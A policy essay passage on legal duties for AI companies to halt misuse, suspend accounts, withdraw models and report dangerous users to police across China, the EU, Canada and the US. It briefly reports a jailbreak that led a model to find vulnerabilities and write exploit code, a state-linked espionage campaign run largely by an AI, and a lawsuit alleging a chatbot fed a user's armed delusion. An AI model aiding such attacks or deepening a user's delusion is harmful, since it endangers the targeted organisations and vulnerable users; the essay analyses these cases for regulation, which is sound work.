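Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) comes closest to a full halt-and-report duty. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the relevant department. If the provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn the user, limit functions, or suspend or end the service, in line with the law and its agreement with the user. It must also keep the records and report the misuse.

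The word "discover" suggests that the duty begins when a provider actually knows of misuse, and the range of responses lets the provider match the halt to the offence. The measures cover companies that sell API access as well as those that run a public chatbot. Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

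Article 14 is nevertheless a poor model for other countries, because Chinese law makes so much illegal. The same measures forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, so a provider may have to report a dissident under the same rule as a bomber. A democratic legislature could adopt the graded halts and the duty to keep records, but apply them only to a short list of serious harms.

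The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses faulty systems rather than dangerous users. Its high-risk systems include software for hiring and for medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This duty to halt does not arise when a criminal misuses a system that conforms to the Act.

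The European Commission's *Article 26* similarly requires deployers to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may endanger people. Someone who uses the system to hurt others usually ignores those instructions, so this duty also does not cover most misuse.

Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers must comply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The law firm Steptoe describes the same postponement for the part of the Act that contains Article 20.

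Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains that the article has applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Its AI Office can first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with a request. But a developer that detects misuse has no duty under Article 93 until the Commission acts.

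Section 51 of Canada's Bill C-34 is much closer to the Tumbler Ridge case. It requires the operator to break off a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, or to kill or seriously injure someone else. The crisis service offered to the user must suit the situation and be available at that moment. The bill does not set a minimum length for the interruption or require the operator to suspend the account. A user could apparently carry on once the chatbot had shown a telephone number, unless regulations under section 52 added something stronger.

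The duty is sensible, but on its own it would have required less than the ban OpenAI imposed in June 2025. It also would not cover a hacker who steals money without endangering anyone's life.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training any model that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. The shutdown would have had to cover the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down when it would use this capability and, when using it, consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

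The clause required a developer to be able to carry out a shutdown and to decide beforehand when it would do so, but did not order a shutdown when the developer found misuse. It thus made the preparation stage of O'Brien's procedure a legal requirement. The clause covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it did not require publishers of open weights to shut down copies beyond their control.

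### Halting at once or watching first

Article 14 requires prompt action, and section 51 requires immediate action. Acting quickly can be a mistake, however, if the misuser has other accounts that the company has not found. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, when a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to spy on companies and governments.

The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. The case unfolded as follows:

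- In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the activity and immediately began an investigation.
- Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and worked with the authorities as they gathered useful intelligence.
- In November 2025, Anthropic published its account.

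Anthropic therefore acted before it had found everything and kept working on the case after the first ban. Its summary does not date the individual bans and warnings. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether the attackers broke into anyone's systems during those ten days, or whether the early bans led them to hide.

An immediate ban is easiest to justify when the model itself is carrying out the attack. The argument for watching first is that a ban tips off the attackers, who can then abandon their other accounts, erase their traces from the computers they have entered, and start again with another company's model. A few days of observation may reveal accounts and victims that the company would otherwise miss.

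Watching misused accounts before banning them can prevent more break-ins than it allows, if it uncovers enough other accounts. Suppose a company knows of four accounts, each used to break into a new organisation every ten days on average. Watching them for three days instead of banning them immediately allows about 1.2 extra break-ins (4 × 3 ÷ 10). If this uncovers six equally active accounts that would otherwise have run for ten more days, the company prevents about six break-ins (6 × 10 ÷ 10). If it uncovers only one, the company prevents about one break-in, and banning the four immediately would have been slightly better.

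The company has to decide whether to keep watching the known accounts before it knows how many more it will find. Organisations that the attackers break into in the meantime are harmed for the sake of protecting others, without having agreed to it. The company can reduce this harm by slowing the known accounts' requests or blocking the most dangerous answers, which the attackers may mistake for an ordinary fault. It should also warn organisations under attack straight away, unless the attackers would see the warning first, for example because they are already reading the organisation's email.

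A halt duty could treat stopping the harmful act separately from suspending the account. The company would have to stop helping with the attack at once, but could delay a visible ban for up to 72 hours if it recorded its reasons and told the authority that receives its reports. A longer delay should require a request from criminal investigators. There is much less reason to delay when a person is planning violence alone, because there is usually no network for the company to uncover, and the police are better placed to do any monitoring.

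### Thirty-eight flags and no restriction

The *Gavalas* suit against Google alleges a delay with no such purpose. Jonathan Gavalas, who lived in Florida, talked to a voice version of Google's Gemini chatbot as if it were his wife. According to the suit, he came to believe the chatbot was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (Fortune, 2026). In late September 2025 he went to the area in tactical gear, armed with knives, to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck. The truck never appeared, and he killed himself a few days later.

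The 38 flags on his account concerned self-harm and violence, and Google allegedly did nothing about them. Google's systems labelled them "sensitive query", according to the summary of the complaint in AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Google responds in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini made clear it was an AI and that its safeguards are meant to guide people in distress to professional help. A "sensitive query" flag does not prove that a user is dangerous, and no court has examined what these flags meant.

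If the allegations are true, Google had many options short of banning him, such as ending the role-play, switching off the voice, or starting each session without any memory of the last. O'Brien and colleagues list session resets as a way to limit what a model can do, and in this case they would also have interrupted a delusion that had grown over weeks. These measures might have protected strangers as well, since he could easily have hurt someone on his armed trip to an airport warehouse.

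A rule like section 51 would have helped only partly. It would have required Gemini to stop and direct him to a crisis service if he said he meant to hurt someone, but a person who ignores that message once may ignore it 38 times. The law should require stronger action when interruptions fail, starting with a human review of the whole account and, if the reviewer shares the concern, a lasting restriction.

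### The costs of cutting someone off

A sudden ban is hardest on a user who is in crisis and attached to the chatbot. The company could switch off the chatbot but keep the account open and use it to connect the user to a trained person. Only displaying "account suspended" protects the company from further bad conversations but does little for the user.

Wide halts also hurt people who had nothing to do with the misuse. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break products customers have built on a model and, in some industries, cause deaths or serious economic harm. Substitutes reduce that danger only if customers have tried them beforehand. An emergency service, for example, cannot safely test a new system during an emergency.

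Closing an account can destroy evidence if the company then deletes the user's data on its ordinary schedule. China's rule requires providers to store the relevant records. Other halt laws should do the same, but they should fix how long the records are kept and tightly limit who may read them, because some will belong to innocent people.

A banned user can also go to a rival or download an open-weight model, and may then be harder to detect. This weakens the case for a ban but does not defeat it, because moving takes time and the alternative may be less capable. Companies could warn one another about the people they ban, but with a shared blacklist, a user banned by mistake at one company would be shut out of them all. They should instead share evidence of an attack, such as the addresses of the computers involved, and leave each company to judge its own users.

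### When to withdraw a whole model

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to deny both to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to withdraw both models from everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In his letter, he invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, required a licence for exports and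 threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export control experts questioned his authority, because people use these models remotely and Anthropic does not generally export them.

The government ordered this halt, but the published reasons describe a jailbreak and a fear of what foreign governments might do, not an actual attack. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and criticises the government for publishing neither the order nor its reasons.

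Anthropic complied, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

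The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked it to lift them. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some lawmakers in Europe called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own models.

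One user's misuse should cost everyone else a model only if it reveals a weakness that other people could exploit. Closing an account deals with a dangerous person but leaves the weakness in place. Anthropic proposes to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little work an attack then needs, and how easily someone can obtain the technique. These are good measures of the danger, but they leave out the people who would lose the model. They also come from a company with an interest in keeping its models on sale. A legal rule would need to consider:

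- how grave the possible harm is, and whether it has already begun
- how much the model adds to what attackers can get elsewhere
- how easily other users could repeat the misuse
- whether a filter, a feature limit or a set of bans would stop it
- who depends on the model, and what they could use instead
- how long a repair would take

A regulator should order a developer to withdraw a model only if the harm is grave, the model adds substantially to it, other users could repeat it, and no narrower halt would work. The needs of users who depend on the model should usually affect how the developer withdraws it. For instance, the developer might leave vetted hospitals connected for a week if attackers could not get in through their accounts.

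O'Brien's rabies case meets this test. The 2025 espionage case does not, because Anthropic could find and ban the accounts, and withdrawing Claude would have cut off every customer to stop one group. The Tumbler Ridge case does not either, because talking about violence requires no special capability and any chatbot could have done the same.

On Anthropic's evidence, the June 2026 order also fails the test because weaker models could do the same work. That evidence comes from the company the order harmed, but the government has published nothing to rebut it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Such a statute should require written reasons, with any secret part going to a judge, and should make an emergency order expire after perhaps 14 days unless renewed. It should also require officials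 to ask whether the company can obey a partial ban without cutting off everyone, since Anthropic could not.

### Appeal and restoration

Bill C-34 contains a good model for appeals, but it applies to social media users, not chatbot users. A social media operator that finds suspected child sexual abuse material, or intimate images shared without consent, must hide it within 24 hours. The user who posted it can then argue that it is neither. The operator may keep the material hidden only if it has reasonable grounds to *believe* that it breaks the rules, a stricter test than the reasonable grounds to *suspect* that justified hiding it. Either side can ask for a second decision. The bill gives chatbot users a way to flag failures and a person to contact with concerns, but no equivalent way to appeal a suspended account.

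The same two steps would suit account suspensions. A company could suspend a user on reasonable suspicion, because delay is dangerous, but would have to restore the account within a few days unless a fuller review found stronger evidence. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, which shows that a right to appeal would be worth having. China's measures require providers to publish how they handle complaints and how long this takes, but do not guarantee that an account will be restored.

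A user needs to know the reason for a ban to contest it, but a dangerous user can learn from the reason how to avoid detection next time. The company could name the rule the user broke without revealing how it found out. If the police are investigating, it could withhold even that for a limited period, provided someone outside the company can check whether the secrecy is still necessary.

Wrongly restoring an account can be worse than wrongly suspending it. The reviewer in *Doe v. OpenAI* allegedly made that mistake by reactivating the stalker's account after a day. If a system has flagged an account for plans to kill someone, a second reviewer should read the account's recent history before anyone restores it. The company could then restore access in stages, starting with ordinary conversation and keeping memory and outside tools off.

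Deployers need a faster procedure because each day without the model harms their users as well as their business. A developer could restore the parts of the product not involved in the misuse while the deployer deals with the rest. Individual users blocked through a deployer are worse off. OpenAI cannot unblock an identifier, so the homework tutor could help a wrongly blocked pupil only by issuing a new code, and a real misuser would get back in the same way.

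When a whole model has been suspended, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer test the repair, possibly with outside help, before restoring service. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extraordinarily strong. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan says the department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments. The halt order left Anthropic with a duty to report misuse that its competitors do not have, and that duty is based on a letter instead of a statute.

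## Reporting a dangerous user to the police

Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity binds only Anthropic. No US federal statute requires AI companies in general to tell the police that a user seems to be planning a killing. Van Dort points out in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI broke neither Canadian nor American law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account to the police.

### What American law compels and what it permits

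Section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, but not to search for it. They must report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge", according to the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first violation and up to $1 million for each later one. For smaller providers, the maximum fines are $600,000 and $850,000, according to PolicyRisk.

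Even under Congress's strictest reporting law for online services, a provider "shall" report an apparent offence but "may" report signs that someone is planning one. The law therefore leaves companies to decide what to do about a crime that has not happened yet, which is the problem most violent chats raise.

Section 2702 of the same title is part of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. It forbids the services it covers from disclosing what their customers write, with some exceptions. Under the emergency exception, section 2702(b)(8), a provider may give a government body the relevant communications if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, according to the text on FindLaw. The exception applies even if that good-faith belief turns out to be wrong. A provider that holds this belief but tells nobody breaks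 no federal rule.

The exception suits an attack that is days away better than one that is months away. In June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers would have struggled to say that the Tumbler Ridge chats required disclosure without delay. A separate exception covers evidence of a crime that the provider obtained "inadvertently", but it is a poor fit for a company that built a classifier to look for such evidence. A company could also rely on the user's consent to its privacy policy, but then the limits on reporting would depend on a document that few users read.

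According to PolicyRisk, the Attorney General must tell two congressional committees each year how many accounts' contents the Department of Justice received through emergency disclosures, and summarise the reasons for the disclosures in cases that ended without charges. The summaries are a rough check on false alarms. But the count leaves out anything a company sends directly to a city police force or a county sheriff.

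### Whether the privacy law covers chatbots

It is unclear whether section 2702 applies to chatbots. It covers two kinds of business, an "electronic communication service" and a "remote computing service", according to vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (2023). An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, as an email provider does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public.

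A chatbot doesn't fit the email category well, because the user is writing to the company's own software and not to another person. In *In re JetBlue Airways* (2005), a federal court in New York held that an airline did not become either kind of service by taking bookings through its website. A chatbot company is more plausibly a remote computing service, since it processes what users submit. But that part of the law protects contents only if the provider isn't authorized to access them for purposes beyond storage and processing, and many chatbot companies' terms let them read chats to improve their products.

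Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the law covers chatbots and use its emergency exception only as a standard of comparison. If the law does cover them, a company needs an emergency, the user's consent or another exception before it may report. It could also argue that it is the intended recipient of its users' messages, because the law lets a recipient consent to disclosure. If the law doesn't cover chatbots, the company may report anything that its own promises and other privacy laws allow. None of these readings requires the company to report anyone.

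OpenAI acts as if the law applies to it. Van Dort notes that the company's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, uses almost the same words as the emergency exception.

### The European duty

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting providers to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. The duty applies when a provider becomes aware of information that makes it suspect such a crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The provider must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which country is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

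Van Dort describes this as a duty on large online platforms, but Article 18 binds hosting services of every size. It applies on suspicion alone, even when the threat is not imminent, so it covers more cases than OpenAI's policy. The same Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users.

Chatbots are less certain to count as hosting services. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A company that rents out servers plainly does this. A chatbot that keeps a user's history arguably does too, but it writes half of each conversation. The definition is harder to apply to a session that leaves no history. If courts read it broadly, an account like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case would probably have triggered a report in Europe.

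### Why Bill C-34 stops short of compulsion

The June text of Canada's Bill C-34, from the House of Commons of Canada, directly addresses police reports in three places but does not require them.

Section 12 provides that nothing in the Act requires an operator to search its service proactively for harmful content, although regulations may require tools that stop users from uploading child sexual abuse material. This gives limited protection in the case of chatbots. "Harmful content" is a defined list that may not include a private statement of an intention to kill, because a threat counts only if it could lead someone to commit violence. Section 12 also exempts the operator only from searching its records, since software must still read every message to carry out the bill's duty to interrupt such conversations.

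Under section 17, the Digital Safety Commission, the regulator that the bill would create, *must* issue guidelines on when an operator *should* notify the RCMP. The guidelines must address content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Unlike OpenAI's test, this threshold does not require imminent danger. The guidelines must also cover what information to send and how.

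An operator would not break the law merely by ignoring the guidelines. The bill gives chatbot operators a "duty to act responsibly", which consists of complying with sections 49 to 57 and with orders granting researchers access to data, but not with section 17. A judge hearing a negligence claim might still treat the guidelines as evidence of what a reasonable company does. Section 52 also lets regulations impose measures for when a user expresses an intention to kill. A future Commission might try to use that power to compel reports, although operators would reply that Parliament chose the word "should" when it addressed reporting to the police.

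Section 58 requires each operator to give the Commission a digital safety plan and to publish a version of it. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police. If the operator has notified the police, it must report how many times, which agencies it notified and in what circumstances. The published version must leave out the circumstances, along with anything else about the notifications that could prejudice a criminal investigation. It may also leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

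An operator could therefore comply by stating that it has no criteria and has notified nobody. Disclosure would still be a real improvement, because outsiders could compare companies' thresholds and ask why one service makes 500 referrals and a similar one makes five. The bill should also require operators to report how many cases their reviewers considered and rejected, because a low number of referrals could otherwise reflect either careful judgement or a lack of reviewers.

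A separate Canadian statute already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, and the bill leaves it in place. In other emergencies, federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent when someone's life, health or safety is threatened. The company must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay, which is awkward if that person is making the threats.

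The bill passed second reading on 29 October, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*. The culture minister, Marc Miller, told reporters after his committee appearance that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The government has a majority, so Miller will largely decide which amendments pass. Debate so far has mostly been about hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to MediaPolicy.ca, rather than police referrals. After the committee finishes, the bill must still pass its remaining stages in the House and then the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

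*Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* (CNA) reported that officials estimated in June that the bill could take a year to pass and that setting up the regulator would take another 18 months. On that schedule, the Commission would not be ready to enforce anything until about the end of 2028, nearly three years after the shooting.

### What the Charter Statement covers

The justice minister must explain how each government bill affects rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The statement for Bill C-34 reached the House of Commons on 19 October. It lists the rights the bill may engage, including freedom of expression, liberty, equality, and the right under section 8 to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure.

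Section 8 matters most for police referrals. It requires a law that authorises a search to strike an appropriate balance between privacy and the state's interest, and to intrude no more than reasonably necessary. The statement also notes that freedom of expression does not protect violence or threats of violence. That exclusion would not help the government defend a rule that also covered novelists and people venting.

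*Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* (Geist, 2026) found that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, an earlier online harms bill that lapsed in 2025, and that the new analysis concerns the age ban and age checks. C-63 would have regulated social media but not chatbots. If Geist is right, the government has offered little new reasoning about sending private chats to the police.

In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in text messages after sending them to someone else's phone. A chatbot user could make a similar argument about words stored on a company's servers. The government's best answer is that under section 17 the company decides whether to report. The government could not give that answer if reporting were compulsory.

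### A test for justified referrals

The October 2026 study by Cheon and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to say when a company should report a user. It starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory holds that people always share information in some context, and that each context has its own norms about where the information may go. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness but not to tell the patient's employer. Telling the employer would break the norms even if the employer learned nothing more than the specialist did.

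The theory describes any flow of information by five elements: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent or a legal requirement. Changing even one element creates a new flow that needs its own justification. Cheon and colleagues apply this to five stages of a referral:

1. Conversation: the user writes to the model to get a response.
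2. Detection: software reads the same words to look for danger.
3. Review: an employee reads them to decide whether to tell the police.
4. Referral: the police receive the conversation and perhaps the user's account details.
5. Subsequent use: prosecutors and courts use it to punish, where the company meant to prevent harm.

Each step may look small, but together they turn a private confession into evidence for the prosecution. Cheon and colleagues assume that companies should use chats only to respond to the user unless they can justify another use. They present this as a moral choice and do not claim that users already expect it. They accept detection and review for safety if the company publishes the scope and standards, but they set much stricter conditions for sharing chats with the state.

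To find those conditions, they compared AI chats with counselling, public posts and private messages. They arrived at eight criteria, drawing on three sets of American rules about breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: federal health-privacy rules, the emergency exception in section 2702, and California's rules for therapists.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
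| Imminence | Harm that is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | A person, place or group at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgement | A decision based on facts in the chat, made by a human, using factors published beforehand | Required |
| Recipient | Police for risks to others; crisis services for self-harm | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Only what is necessary to prevent the harm | Required |
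| Control over later use | Separate limits on punishing the user for the chat itself | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Published rules in advance; telling the user once the danger has passed | Required in advance; recommended afterwards |

A company can never justify a referral that fails a required condition. It can justify a referral that fails a presumptive condition only under a narrow exception it published beforehand, such as the exception for concrete preparation.

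The framework works well for planned violence but poorly for hacking. It defines severity as danger to life or physical safety, so a company could not justify reporting someone who was emptying pension accounts. Cheon and colleagues drew their criteria from rules about patients and private messages, where a risk to property seldom justifies breaking a confidence, but a business customer running an attack through an API has not confided in anyone. A law that covers both kinds of misuse would need a different severity test for each.

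### What six companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues then checked the companies' public documents against the criteria, leaving out the one that only the state can meet. Three of the four authors independently judged each company on eight points. They all agreed on 40 of the 48 judgements at first, and on 41 after settling which of a company's documents should take precedence. The majority decided the rest. The authors acknowledge that this agreement shows they applied their guidelines consistently but doesn't show that the guidelines were right.

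| Company | Dangers that may lead to disclosure | Who decides, or on what basis | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; the privacy policy adds property, rights and breaches of its terms | Trained staff | Police |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Good-faith belief | Government and police, among others |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Company's belief | Police |
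| Meta | Emergencies such as imminent bodily harm; also fraud, rights, property and other grounds | Good-faith belief | Police and others |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Good-faith belief | Not named |
| xAI | Harm to rights or property, or to anyone's personal safety | Not stated | Not named |

Most of the broad wording in these companies' policies permits disclosure without committing the company to it, which makes it a poor basis for ranking them from cautious to eager. Google's policy would let it report far more than OpenAI's safety notice describes, but it gives the public no reason to expect that Google will report anyone. In its narrower notice, OpenAI says that it does notify the police when a case meets its test.

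OpenAI's narrow limit on police reports holds only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy, as the study's main reading assumes. If the privacy policy prevails, none of the six companies has narrowed its referrals. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the privacy policy saying that the safety notice governs reports to the police.

None of the six companies requires an identifiable target. Only OpenAI says that people decide whether to refer a user, and only Microsoft says it limits how much information it hands over. Five promise to tell users about government requests for their data, but none promises to tell them about reports it initiates. Someone the police investigated and cleared might never learn that a chatbot company had reported them.

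The documents do not show what the companies do in practice, so the study cannot detect whether a company with vague rules has careful reviewers.

### The case for compulsion

Van Dort, writing for a law and technology journal at the University of Minnesota, argues that the present system exposes the public to companies' whims and leaves companies to make hard decisions about confidential data without clear guidance. She proposes a duty modelled on section 2258A. Companies would have to send content their systems flag as a serious threat to a central tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. As under section 2258A, companies would not have to search for such content.

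Her best point is that an independent expert, unlike the company, has no commercial interest in whether a user is reported. A company that reports too little endangers strangers, but reporting too much offends its customers. A common duty would also mean that a user's chance of being reported no longer depended on which chatbot they chose.

The comparison with child abuse images is weaker, because reporting a violent chat depends on a prediction about what the user will do, and section 2258A does not require companies to report predictions. Van Dort concedes that her law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where no threat was clearly imminent. This is a serious concession, because Tumbler Ridge created the demand for a law. A duty limited to clear, imminent threats would mostly require reports that OpenAI already promises to make, though it would also bind companies that have made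 no such promise.

She expects companies to adapt easily because many already operate under Article 18 in Europe. That may be true of social networks, but it is less certain for chatbots because it is still unclear whether they count as hosting services.

### The case against compulsion

Michael Geist objects mainly to surveillance. He distinguishes rules about what a chatbot tells people, which resemble ordinary product safety rules, from rules about what people tell a chatbot. He argues that the second kind pushes companies to watch their users more closely and to report them on weaker evidence. Almost everything people write now passes through some company's servers, and Geist argues that the same logic would extend to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage.

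Geist pointed out in a separate piece about Bill C-63 that the government had deliberately exempted private messages and ruled out compulsory searching. It did so after critics attacked a 2021 proposal that combined proactive monitoring with rapid reports to the police. He thinks a chat with an AI is closer to a private message than to a public post, because nobody else sees it. Bill C-34 kept the rule against compulsory searching but gave chatbots no exemption for private conversations.

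This objection is strong against a duty to search but weaker against a duty to report what a company has already found. OpenAI's software and staff had read the Tumbler Ridge chats before anyone proposed a law, so a report to the police would have widened an intrusion that had already begun. Geist would reply that a company facing penalties will monitor more to protect itself. It might equally monitor less, to avoid learning things it would have to report. A legislature therefore can't assume that a duty to report will leave monitoring unchanged.

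Geist would require companies to publish their safety policies, including their standards for escalating a case, and to release yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. If the published standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Section 58 of Bill C-34 adopts much of this. But transparency alone would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, because the company believed the user did not meet its standard.

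Robert Diab objects mainly that the company sees only the chat, while threat assessors judge a person's intent, capability and inclination partly from psychiatric history, criminal records and access to weapons. He adds that the police, who would have to sort the doubtful referrals, are already busy with cybercrime and digital evidence. He thinks a strict duty would turn technology companies into private predictors of violent crime.

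He also fears that people will stop using chatbots to work through difficult emotions if any remark could lead to a police visit. Some indirect evidence supports this. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, people viewed privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles less often and searched less for terms that might attract the government's attention. Those studies concerned state surveillance, so they do not show how chatbot users would react to a narrow rule about planned killings. Clear public criteria might reassure people who now have to guess what will be reported.

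Diab prefers voluntary standards. After the shooting, OpenAI agreed to set up a direct line to the RCMP, consult specialists in privacy, mental health and policing, and review past cases. He wants governments to negotiate similar agreements with other large providers. This approach is faster, since OpenAI made its promises within weeks while Bill C-34 may take years. But seven months later, Cheon and colleagues still could not find the facts that determine whether a user is referred to the police in any company's public documents. An agreement that outsiders cannot check depends on the company's goodwill, which may fade once government pressure eases.

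### A body that screens reports

Under both Van Dort's tipline and the triage agency that Diab considers, the company would report to trained threat assessors outside the police. The assessors would pass on to the police only the cases that warranted it.

Which cases companies report matters more than who sits on the panel. Van Dort would have them report whatever their algorithms flag. In the illustrative service used earlier to explain false positives, the company would then report about 100,000 harmless users, compared with about 5,000 if its own staff reviewed the flags first. If each file took an hour and an assessor worked 1,700 hours a year, the unreviewed flags would occupy about 59 full-time assessors and the reviewed ones about three. Either is affordable. The better reason for company review is that it would keep strangers at a public agency from reading the conversations of 95,000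 harmless people.

Diab's objection that the assessors would still have only fragments is correct if they see nothing but the chat. It loses much of its force if they can check other records, but an agency that can look up the psychiatric and police history of anyone a chatbot company names would be a powerful surveillance body. A compromise would be to release information in stages:

1. The company sends the relevant excerpt with a code in place of the user's name.
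2. If an assessor finds a credible threat, the company supplies the name.
3. The assessor asks the police only whether they hold records of firearms, threats or earlier calls to the home.
4. The agency then closes the case, arranges contact with a health service, or refers the user to the police.

At Tumbler Ridge, the third step would have linked the chats with the police record of guns and mental-health calls.

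Screening takes time, so a company that believes an attack is hours away should call the police directly and notify the agency too. The agency should delete cases a fixed period after closing them, because investigators would be tempted to use a permanent file of people who once worried a chatbot company.

Bill C-34 does not create such a body. Its Commission would write the guidelines, and the reports would go to the RCMP.

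### When a company's search becomes the government's

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so police investigating a crime usually need a warrant to search. The amendment does not restrict a private company acting for its own reasons. If OpenAI reads a chat to enforce its rules and then tells the police about it, the government has not searched anything. But if the government compels or strongly encourages a company to search, the company can become the government's agent, and its searches then have to satisfy the amendment.

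Under *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search even when the government does not require it. Federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and allowed testing in some other situations. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and made clear that it wanted the tests and their results.

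*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied these principles to online reports. AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email as known child sexual abuse material. AOL sent the email and all four attachments to NCMEC without opening them. An analyst there opened the email and looked at every image. Walter Ackerman argued that this was a search without a warrant.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, it held that NCMEC was a governmental entity because Congress had given it special powers and duties, or that NCMEC at least acted as the government's agent. NCMEC had also gone further than AOL, whose software had matched only one image. The same court still upheld Ackerman's conviction in 2020 because the analyst had relied in good faith on the law as people then understood it.

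AOL itself was not the problem in that case. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), another appeals court held that the duty to report did not make AOL a government agent when it chose to scan its users' files. That choice protects these prosecutions. If Congress required AI companies to search chats for planned violence and report what they found, defendants would have a strong argument that the searches were the government's, carried out on millions of people without a warrant or individual suspicion. Courts might then exclude the chats from trial, along with evidence the police found by using them, which could make some dangerous people harder to convict.

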